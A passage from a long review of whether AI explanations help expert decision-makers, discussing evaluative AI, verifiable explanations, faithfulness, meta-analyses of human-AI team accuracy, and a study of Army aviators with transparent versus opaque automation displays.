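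A more recent study of AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance. An analyst with 200 alerts to clear would probably start clicking "backup" just to see the system's answer.

Miller's objection is that forcing only delays the recommendation. Once the label appears, the system still explains its own answer and gives no feedback on the analyst's. A system could instead respond to what she chose. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that challenges a person whose judgement seems to contradict an earlier one. Such software might show the analyst a nearly identical transfer from March that she classified as theft. She would then have to say what makes this one different.

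### Evidence for and against each possibility

Miller's own proposal, *evaluative AI*, goes further and generally withholds the recommendation altogether. The system may narrow the possibilities to a manageable list, but the expert decides which to explore, and for each one the system shows the evidence on both sides. For the overnight transfer, the full list might look like this:

| Possibility | Evidence for | Evidence against |
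|---|---|---|
| Data theft | The address is new; the files included payroll records | The account normally runs backups |
| Backup to a new provider | The account normally runs backups; 40 gigabytes is the usual size | The IT department has no record of a change |
| Software fault | The server had restarted an hour earlier | It sent each file only once |

A conventional explanation of "probable data theft" would likely have mentioned the new address and the missing record, but not the backup account or the usual size of a backup.

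Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this on a measure called *weight of evidence*. It compares how probable a piece of evidence e would be if a hypothesis h were true and if it were false:

weight = log₁₀ [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of thefts go to a new address but only 2% of other large transfers do. The ratio is 30, so the new address has a weight of about +1.48 for theft. Suppose 5% of thefts come from the backup account, compared with 50% of other large transfers. That ratio is 0.1, which gives a weight of −1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under either hypothesis, their weights add up to +0.48, which multiplies the odds of theft by three.

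If one large transfer in 100 is a theft, the new address alone would raise the probability of theft to about 23%. Considering the backup account as well lowers it to about 3%. An explanation that left out the backup account could therefore mislead her badly even if everything in it were true.

In experiments by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who received recommendations, but they also rejected right answers slightly more often.

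A later test was less favourable. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 lay participants whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of which were misleading. One group worked without AI. Three groups received a recommendation, alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but the fifth group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that received only a recommendation.

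The difference was in how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present. All three kinds of recommendation lowered this threshold, and the one with an explanation lowered it most. People shown evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. Participants with more knowledge of the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different.

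Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. If the analyst needed less evidence to conclude that a colleague had stolen data, she would make more false accusations, even if her overall accuracy stayed the same. But a lower threshold isn't always worse. The analyst would also miss fewer thefts, and people working alone in this experiment were quite reluctant to say that a theme was present.

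The extra time is harder to defend. If an analyst made 180 decisions a day and the same times applied, exploring the evidence would add almost an hour to her day compared with using recommendations. Miller recognises this and intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the expert is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations but argues that the effort can be worthwhile for such decisions.

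Listing hypotheses can also hide a clear answer. If the new address belonged to a known criminal group, a table that gave theft, backup and software fault equal space would make an obvious case of theft look uncertain. The system could prevent this by leaving out unlikely hypotheses. But if theft is at 97% and the system drops every hypothesis that is much less likely, only theft is left, and the list has become a recommendation. The filter can also remove the right answer, and then the analyst may never consider it.

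### An answer that is quick to check

When a system argues for its answer, the problem may be that the analyst can't check the answer, not that the system gives one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI is asked whether any path through a maze leads to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

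Even a poor AI system can be useful if a person can quickly check its answers. In another of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but she can always tell when it is right. She takes its answer in those cases and solves the rest herself, so she is right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). A persuasive explanation from the same AI would have made her less accurate, because most of the answers it supported would have been wrong.

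For the analyst, the most useful thing the system could show might be the company's list of approved suppliers. If the new address belongs to a backup provider on the list, she can rule out theft in about two minutes. If it doesn't, she has to search the logs herself. More generally, suppose a check takes v minutes and settles the question with probability q, and working the case out alone takes s minutes. The average time with the check is

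v + (1 − q)s

so the check saves time when v is less than qs. If the search takes 40 minutes and half of these alerts turn out to involve approved suppliers, the average falls from 40 minutes to 22.

This check works in only one direction, because an address missing from the list doesn't prove theft. The maze has the same limitation, since a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't show that no path exists. Which explanation is useful also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't settle it. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to show the shortest path to each exit. Verifying the answer then requires evidence about the alternatives, much as Miller proposes.

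Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that explanations had this effect. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and the studies already had results when they did so.

They acknowledge that most real tasks are not like mazes. A system may give a credible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. The future is also partly random, so no explanation could have let an analyst verify the EPSS forecast on 15 June. Even the eventual outcome for one flaw would barely test it.

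Evidence is also harder to check when the data is large. The monitoring system might report that no other server had contacted the new address. This is a claim about millions of records, so the analyst can't confirm it by reading a few of them. She could repeat the search with a different program, but then she would be relying on that program.

When an expert can't check a system's answer, Fok and Weld think it is unfair to judge her reliance on it by how the case turned out. They use the term *strategy-graded* reliance for accepting an answer when the system is more likely than the expert to be right, given what she could know at the time. If she is right 60% of the time and the system 99.999%, she should follow it when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. The system's track record on similar cases is therefore more useful to her than its reasons.

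### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

A system could keep its recommendation but explain why it might be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual kind of explanation in a fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants were online workers, not professional fact-checkers. Each judged eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage.

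One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which identified where the evidence conflicted or agreed and how this affected the model's certainty. A control group saw only the verdict and the percentage. All three groups could open the two documents the model had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was right for half the claims, and certainty was above 50% for half. The table shows how often people used the verdict.

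| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdict | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

People used right verdicts far more often than wrong ones, and confident verdicts more often than doubtful ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.164), and its effect did not depend on whether the verdict was right or how certain it was. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used both right and wrong verdicts a little more often, as one would expect from the case against persuasion, but this difference could be due to chance.

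The documents seem to have mattered more than the explanations. Only three participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind a link, and between 10% and 28% of people clicked it. In a small pilot, the researchers asked whether each claim was true. People focused so much on the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question to get them to consider the AI's verdict.

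Explanations replaced some of this reading. People in the control group were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups). The three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so a decent summary may have saved effort without doing harm. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory, which is understandable when one paragraph raises the certainty and the next lowers it.

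These results support giving experts the evidence, at least when there are only two short documents. They don't show that this would work for an analyst with a night of server logs. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, which an intelligence analyst would want to know, and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics.

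### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A clear and helpful explanation may justify a system's answer without faithfully describing how the system reached it. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the fact-checking experiment, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness, which are easy to confuse with it. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it coherent, and *useful* if it helps them achieve their goal. Sun warns that an unfaithful explanation may give people unjustified confidence and conceal the ways a model fails.

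For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than being able to check the answer. For example, if the supplier list shows that the new address belongs to the company's backup provider, the analyst has a good reason to reject "probable data theft", whether or not the model used the list.

An explanation's faithfulness matters more when the expert can't check the answer, or when she uses the stated reasons to learn when to trust the system. Suppose a model flags transfers as possible theft because they are large, but its explanations keep citing a new address. She will learn to be wary of its alerts whenever the company changes suppliers, and she won't expect it to miss a thief who sends small files to a new address.

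With evaluative AI, the analyst can check each item in a table of evidence, but not how the model chose the items. A model that already ranks theft as the most likely explanation might list only weak evidence against it, and the table would look balanced while still being biased towards theft.

Her team could test a stated reason by changing the detail it cites. They could give the model the same transfer with a familiar address and see whether it still reports theft. If it does, the new address was probably not decisive, although the time and the payroll files might have been enough without it. Sun describes similar methods, which delete or replace parts of a model's input and measure how the output changes. Researchers have also proposed several measures of faithfulness for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out, but part of Sun's thesis examines whether those measures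 are reliable.

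## Whether explanations improve experts' decisions

The four views differ first on how an explanation affects a decision. Designers who show the reasoning every time expect it to help the expert catch mistakes, while those who would show her evidence instead of reasoning expect an explanation mostly to make her agree. Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with and without AI, and several research teams have pooled the results. But most of these experiments didn't isolate the effect of the explanation, and many tested students or paid online workers.

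### Four accuracies, three comparisons

Suppose a hospital tests a system that classifies scans as "fracture" or "no fracture". The hospital scores the same 100 scans in four ways (the numbers are invented).

| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 85 |
| Physician with the AI's output | 76 |
| Physician with the output and an explanation | 80 |

The explanation helped the physician judge 4 more scans in 100 correctly. The partnership judged 10 more correctly than the physician alone but 5 fewer than the AI alone, so a study that didn't measure the AI alone would have reported a clear success.

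The gain could come entirely from the physician agreeing with the AI more often, even if she catches fewer of its mistakes. Suppose the AI gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. With the output alone, she accepts 68 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, for 76 correct decisions. With the explanation, she accepts 74 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, for 80 correct decisions.

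When there are only two possible answers, the comparison with the AI alone comes down to a subtraction:

accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = wrong answers she rejects − right answers she rejects

With the explanation, the difference is 6 − 11 = −5. To do better than the AI, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, even though the AI gives nearly six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

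In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) separate two outcomes. *Human augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that it does better than either the person or the AI alone. They accept that augmentation is the more relevant measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A person who catches a few disastrous errors is also worth keeping, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. Neither measure isolates the explanation's contribution. Doing so requires comparing the last two rows of the table.

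### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments score people in different ways, the analyses below use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

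Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their automated successor for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to search for papers, judge whether they qualify and extract the numbers. It reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, and 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI alone.

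Two other analyses compared AI advice with and without an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included 27. Both covered only classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers. The table gives each g with its 95% interval.

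| Synthesis | With AI, against the person alone | With AI, against the better of the two | With an explanation, against the output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | – |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | – | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
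| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | – | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

(In the last two rows, the first column covers only AI advice that came with an explanation.)

In all four analyses, AI advice helps people by a medium amount. In the two by Vaccaro and her co-authors, a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone, as in the hospital example. The 2024 figure for this comparison was slightly lower when limited to decisions, as opposed to creative work, at −0.27.

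The last column matters most here, and its effects are tiny. In experiments where individual accuracy varies by about 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 is an improvement of about one point, compared with about five points from the AI's answer itself.

Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated how much each study's methods could have biased its results. Explanations appeared to help most in the studies at high risk of bias (0.28) and least in those at low risk (0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14). Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

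These averages also mix the effects of explanations and confidence information. Schemmer and colleagues counted showing the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag counted some displays with a confidence score as having no explanation. If confidence information is useful, Schemmer's choice would make explanations look better and Haag's would make them look worse. So neither analysis measures exactly what reasons add beyond the AI's output and its confidence.

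Vaccaro and her co-authors got conflicting results about explanations in two analyses. In 2024, they found no significant difference in augmentation (gains over people working alone) or synergy when the AI explained itself, and they suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention. In 2026, they found that explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002).

The newer result is weak evidence that explanations caused the gains. It comes from comparing experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI models. Vaccaro and her co-authors call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their automated method is also new. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which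 papers to include. Most of the disagreements were over papers whose full text the second agent couldn't open.

Human factors research, which is closer to the work of pilots and controllers, looks slightly more favourable. A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work found an overall trend towards benefits, with promising results for situation awareness and performance when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. However, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

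These two findings are compatible. Most experiments can show effects in the same direction even if the average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, especially with only ten experiments. Transparent displays also tend to include predictions and constraints as well as reasons, so any benefit from transparency may not come from the explanations.

### Tutors and lay people

Few of these experiments can show whether experts use explanations differently from other people, because that requires both groups to do the same task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants. Everyone first studied guidelines that define effective praise as specific and crediting the student's effort rather than ability. They then read short messages in which a tutor praised a student, and judged whether the praise was effective.

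The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right in 80% of cases. It showed a label alone, a label with written reasons, a label with the relevant words highlighted, or a label with both. Each participant judged 20 messages with each display and 20 without AI. The table shows percentages.

| | Correct: tutors | Correct: lay people | Errors where the AI was wrong: tutors | Errors where the AI was wrong: lay people | Errors where the AI was right: tutors | Errors where the AI was right: lay people |
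|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 | 71.4 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| Label only | 70.3 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Label and reasons | 72.6 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7 | 76.2 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
| All three | 72.9 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The AI alone scored 80%, and no group with any display reached that score. Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and significantly reduced under-reliance. Written reasons and highlighting both made people slower, and neither had a significant effect on accuracy.

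The tutors' figures show how this happened. With written reasons, they made 5 percentage points fewer errors where the AI was right and 9 points more where it was wrong. Because the AI was right four times out of five, the result was a small net gain:

0.8 × 5.0 − 0.2 × 9.0 = 2.2 points

If the explanations had the same two effects with a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 64%, and below that the explanations would make the tutors' decisions worse.

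The reasons did not help tutors tell right advice from wrong. Calculated from the group averages, d′, the sensitivity measure researchers use for planning displays, was about 0.41 with the label alone and 0.34 with reasons. Lay people showed a similar small drop.

Chen and colleagues conclude that experts rely on AI too little and novices too much. The tutors did reject more advice of both kinds, but the experiment is a weak test of expertise. Without AI, the tutors scored no better than the lay people. The tutors were 22 on average, and everyone had just received the same short training. Experts normally have relevant knowledge that other people lack, but these tutors apparently didn't, at least as the scoring measured it. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided which praise was effective, so a tutor whose experience suggested otherwise would have been marked wrong.

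The design may also have encouraged people to trust the AI. Its first five suggestions with every display were right.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably due to chance. If the true effect of an explanation is 0.09, an experiment that compares two separate groups needs about 1,940 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 people in each group, results would typically fall between −0.30 and 0.48. One team could report that explanations do harm and another that they help a good deal, even if the true effect were the same small benefit in both studies.

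Haag's data partly support this. When he removed five unusual estimates out of 68, the share of variation that sampling error couldn't explain fell from 50% to 15%, and the average effect hardly changed. Such a large drop suggests that the results of most of these experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, although removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent.

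The AI's accuracy can also reverse the effect of explanations, as the tutors' figures show. Even if people responded to explanations in the same way in two experiments, the explanations could make their decisions more accurate in one and less accurate in the other because one experiment used a better model.

The effect of pairing a person with an AI also depends on which is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs did better than either one alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

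| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By changing the AI's answers, people gained a net 17 correct answers per 100 cases in the bird task but lost a net 4 per 100 in the hotel task. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems likely, since someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about one.

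*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of explanation on law-school admission questions and on reviews of books and beer. Chen and his co-authors cite it as a case where pairs did better than either member alone, while Schemmer and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can persuade people to follow wrong suggestions. Both can be true, because a pair can benefit from the AI's answers even if the explanations add nothing or do some harm. Whether such a study counts for or against explanations therefore depends on whether the pair is compared with each member working alone or with a pair that sees the AI's answers without explanations.

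Haag also uses cognitive fit theory to explain the conflict. According to the theory, people perform better when information comes in the form their task requires, because they don't have to convert it first. He cites a medical imaging study in which people did better with a simple account of why the AI chose its answer than with more detailed explanations, and an investment study in which similar accounts sometimes made decisions worse. In his own data, the form of the explanation made no significant difference. The figures were 0.11 for lists of influential facts, 0.07 for similar past examples, and −0.02 for descriptions of what would have changed the answer. This is consistent with the theory, since the same form can suit one task and not another, but that also makes it hard to predict which explanation will work.

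### What an explanation can add

Another, more specific hypothesis is that an explanation helps people judge advice when it contains facts they lack and can check, and otherwise mainly makes them agree with the advice. Decision theory shows why this might be so.

A physician might use an AI system to help decide whether a patient has an infection. If the system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and she can't tell which ones, her best policy is to accept every answer.

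One version of the system explains its answer by citing the patient's fever and cough. She has already read about both in the chart, and the system cites them just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. The explanation therefore doesn't help her tell good answers from bad ones, and 80% is still the best she can do.

A second version shows her the date of the blood sample it used. Some samples turn out to be from an earlier hospital stay.

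| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current sample (75 cases) | 72 | 3 |
| Old sample (25 cases) | 8 | 17 |

Now she can accept the answers based on current samples and reject the others, which makes her right in 72 + 17 = 89 cases. The date is worth up to 9 percentage points. In general,

value of the explanation = A(K, output, explanation) − A(K, output)

where K is what the expert already knows and A is the accuracy of the best possible rule for deciding from the information in brackets. If she checks the date of every sample anyway, the date is already part of K, and the same explanation is worth nothing to her.

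She also has to be able to check the facts. If a language model wrote "based on current blood results" whether or not the sample was current, the phrase would appear equally often with right and wrong answers. It would be as uninformative as the fever and the cough, but probably more convincing.

This value is an upper limit, and people may fall short of it or even do worse than they would without the explanation. The behavioural value, the change in people's actual accuracy, can also be misleadingly high. If the fever-and-cough explanation persuades a sceptical physician to accept 90% of the system's answers instead of 70%, regardless of whether they are correct, her accuracy rises from 62% to 74%.

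That 12-point gain is larger than an ideal decision-maker could get from the sample date, yet the explanation gave her no information about the case. A note stating that the system is right 80% of the time could have persuaded her just as well, and would have been more honest. Relying more on the system could also never raise her accuracy above 80%. Improved accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation informed someone, unless they also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

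Several results fit the hypothesis. In the tutor experiment, everyone could see the message and had read the guidelines, so the AI's reasons mostly applied rules people knew to words they could see. With these reasons, people agreed with the AI more but were no better at telling when it was right. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found much the same in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. Their participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and the explanations were decision rules that probably pointed to details already in the case. AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, and people could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but the explanations had no significant effect on this ability.

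Fok and Weld's review is consistent with the hypothesis, since it found clear benefits only where explanations let people check the answer. The hypothesis would also explain why Haag found no difference between forms of explanation. An explanation's form, such as a list of influential facts, doesn't determine whether it contains a fact the reader lacks.

The University of Western Australia's 200-mission experiment, however, is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Students became better at judging advice when the display showed the system's calculations, although every fact they needed was already on the screen. They had only 25 seconds, and a fact that someone has no time to find, or a sum she has no time to do, can't help her. So K should include only what the expert can use before she has to decide, which may be much less than what is in front of her. Explanations may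 therefore be more valuable to someone working with large, changing data than they are in a test without time pressure.

A new fact isn't always enough either. In experiments by Cabrera and his co-authors, some participants also learned how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, which they could hardly have known otherwise. Working with the AI, they still did worse at detecting fake reviews than the AI did alone. Such a fact helps only if people can combine it with some judgement of their own, and these participants were barely better than guessing when they judged the reviews themselves.

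### Separating the facts from the expertise

That last result suggests a rival hypothesis. Explanations may do little in most experiments because most participants know little about the task. An expert could notice that the same reasons don't fit the case and reject the answer. If so, the poor averages reflect the use of online workers and students as participants, and shouldn't discourage anyone from giving explanations to physicians.

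The pooled evidence doesn't settle whether explanations improve experts' decisions. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participants. In the 2026 one, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did, but those other people included students as well as professionals, and the gain was from AI assistance as a whole rather than from explanations alone. The 2024 meta-analysis did find that it mattered whether people were better than the AI, but experts aren't always better. A radiologist may know far more than a student and still be less accurate than a very good system, in which case her corrections could make the results less accurate.

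An experiment could separate the two hypotheses by varying expertise and the facts independently. For example, researchers could recruit infectious-disease specialists and cardiologists and give them all cases from both fields. Each physician would be an expert on half the cases and much less of one on the rest, so differences between the groups in general ability or motivation would matter less.

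For every case, the physician first records her own judgement. She then sees the AI's answer in one of three forms:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with reasons that restate facts from the chart she has just read.
- The answer with one relevant fact that isn't in the chart, such as the date of the sample, and a link to the record that confirms it.

The second and third versions should be equally long and well written. Everyone should know the AI's overall accuracy from the start, so that an explanation can't help merely by correcting a low opinion of the system. The study should compare how well the physicians tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, not the physicians' overall accuracy. The two hypotheses predict different improvements on this measure over showing the answer alone.

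| | If new facts make the difference | If expertise makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Restated reasons, own field | Little or none | Clear |
| Restated reasons, other field | Little or none | Little or none |
| New fact, own field | Clear | Clear |
| New fact, other field | Clear | Little or none |

The first and last rows can show whether explanations help because experts find faults in the reasoning or because they learn a new fact. If specialists judge advice better after reading reasons that contain nothing new, they must be using their expertise to find faults in the reasoning. If cardiologists benefit from the sample date in an infection case almost as much as infection specialists do, most of the benefit comes from learning the date.

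The experiment would need many cases where the AI is wrong. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that physicians reject would take about 390 judgements of wrong answers per condition. If each physician judged eight wrong answers per condition, the experiment would need at least 50 physicians, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

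The new fact could well help specialists a great deal and everyone else hardly at all. A cardiologist might read that the sample is three weeks old without knowing whether that matters for this infection. To test this, the researchers could give half the participants an extra sentence saying how quickly such results go out of date. If the sentence closed the gap between specialists and the others, the cardiologists had been missing a second fact; otherwise, the specialists' advantage would lie in some skill that one more sentence can't supply.

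## Too much and too little explanation

In the pooled experiments, explanations improved people's accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Even a minor drawback can outweigh a benefit that small. But leaving out an explanation has drawbacks too, and they may affect someone else, such as a trainee who never learns to judge a case or a customer who never hears why a bank turned him down.

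### The costs on a ship's bridge

Suppose an officer on a ferry at night uses a system that proposes course changes to avoid other ships. It proposes a turn to starboard and fills the screen with its reasons. This could do harm in several ways:

- **Lost time.** She reads for ten seconds. If the ferry and another ship are approaching each other at 20 knots, they are about 100 metres closer when she finishes.
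- **Missed events elsewhere.** While she reads, she isn't looking out of the window, where she might have seen an unlit fishing boat.
- **Unearned trust.** Four separate reasons look thorough, but all four depend on the same faulty radar track.
- **Buried facts.** The ninth line mentions that the chart is older than the latest survey, which found a sandbank on the new course.

If the screen showed only "turn to starboard", she would have other problems. She might not notice an error, such as the system mistaking a moving ship for an anchored one. She might reject sound advice because the turn led towards shallow water, not knowing that the system had allowed for the tide. After a month of unexplained turns, she might form a wrong mental model, believing that the system always gives way to larger ships when it was responding to their speed. After a collision, she couldn't account for her decision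 to investigators, because she wouldn't know why the system had proposed the turn.

Experimental evidence suggests that too much detail can hide what matters. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) cites a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people all of a model's internal workings made them worse at detecting its flaws, probably because they had too much to take in. According to the survey, even machine-learning experts can get frustrated with a decision tree ten or more levels deep. Ten levels of yes-or-no questions can lead to 1,024 end points.

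A correct explanation can also go out of date when the situation keeps changing. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), people watched an AI system play a game and predicted its next move. A display listed the top five moves from the previous turn. People who used a redesigned version of the explanations understood the system better overall, but they also took more of their predictions from that list. On one turn, the game had changed so much that the right answer wasn't on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the redesigned version predicted the move, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original. The study tested people on a game rather than expert work, but the ferry officer could make the same mistake by steering according to reasons that were true a minute ago but no longer are.

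Without an explanation, staff can't account for an AI system's decision, and this is easiest to see in a bank. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers about the AI systems they used, including five bankers and loan officers whose software approved or refused loans. This wasn't strictly a human-AI partnership, because the software made the decision. Customers asked the staff for reasons, and the staff often had none. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and all he could do was apologise.

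The staff wanted an explanation they could pass on to the customer, including what the customer might change to get a different answer. Sometimes they also thought the software had missed something, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency, but they had few ways to record it. In those cases, a better explanation alone would have left them defending a decision they believed was wrong.

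### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied too much and too little explanation using a system that recommends songs. They varied how sound and how complete its explanations were. An explanation is *sound* if what it says is correct, and *complete* if it identifies all the underlying causes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes these as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". If the ferry system took account of speed, tide and depth, an explanation that correctly mentioned only speed would be sound but incomplete. One that mentioned all three but got the tide's direction wrong would be complete but unsound.

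Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises a study in which participants saw recommended songs with explanations that differed in soundness and completeness, and then said why they thought the system had chosen a song. Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate mental models, but required effort. Complete but unsound explanations seemed to give more benefit for the effort, though they reduced trust. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least. These took more effort and led to more requests for clarification.

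Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. That seems reasonable for song recommendations, where a wrong reason does little damage, but the ferry officer would be safer with no information about the tide than with wrong information. The study also measured how well people understood the system, not how well they made decisions. A complete explanation is rarely possible when a system draws on millions of records, so the designer has to choose what to leave out.

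### Twenty-four Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, gives the strongest recent warning against showing too much, although its data support the warning less well than its conclusions suggest. The study tested 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In each of four ten-minute sessions, they did four tasks at once: pressing a button when a light came on, setting a radio when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks.

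Software could take over any of these tasks and do it about as well as a beginner, or slightly better. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model that gave a score to each of 192 combinations of task demands. If the estimate rose above an upper threshold, a task was due to be automated, and if it fell below a lower one, a task was due to be handed back. With *voluntary* handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With *forced* handoffs, the software made the change and the aviator couldn't refuse.

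The *transparent* display had an extra panel showing the current workload estimate and the two thresholds, so the aviator could see why the software was acting. The panel also let the aviator adjust, to some extent, how the software made its decisions. The *opaque* display had only the switches. Each aviator worked with all four combinations of display and handoff.

Vogl and colleagues found that transparent displays raised workload (p = .002) and that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005). Voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness (p < .001) and trust (p = .002), while display type had no significant effect on trust (p = .098). They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handoffs by default, with transparency only on demand or in certain phases, such as training.

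Their own averages don't fit all of this. In the table below, comprehension and projection are scores from 0 to 1 on questions the aviators answered while the simulation was paused. Higher is better in every row except self-rated workload.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
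| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
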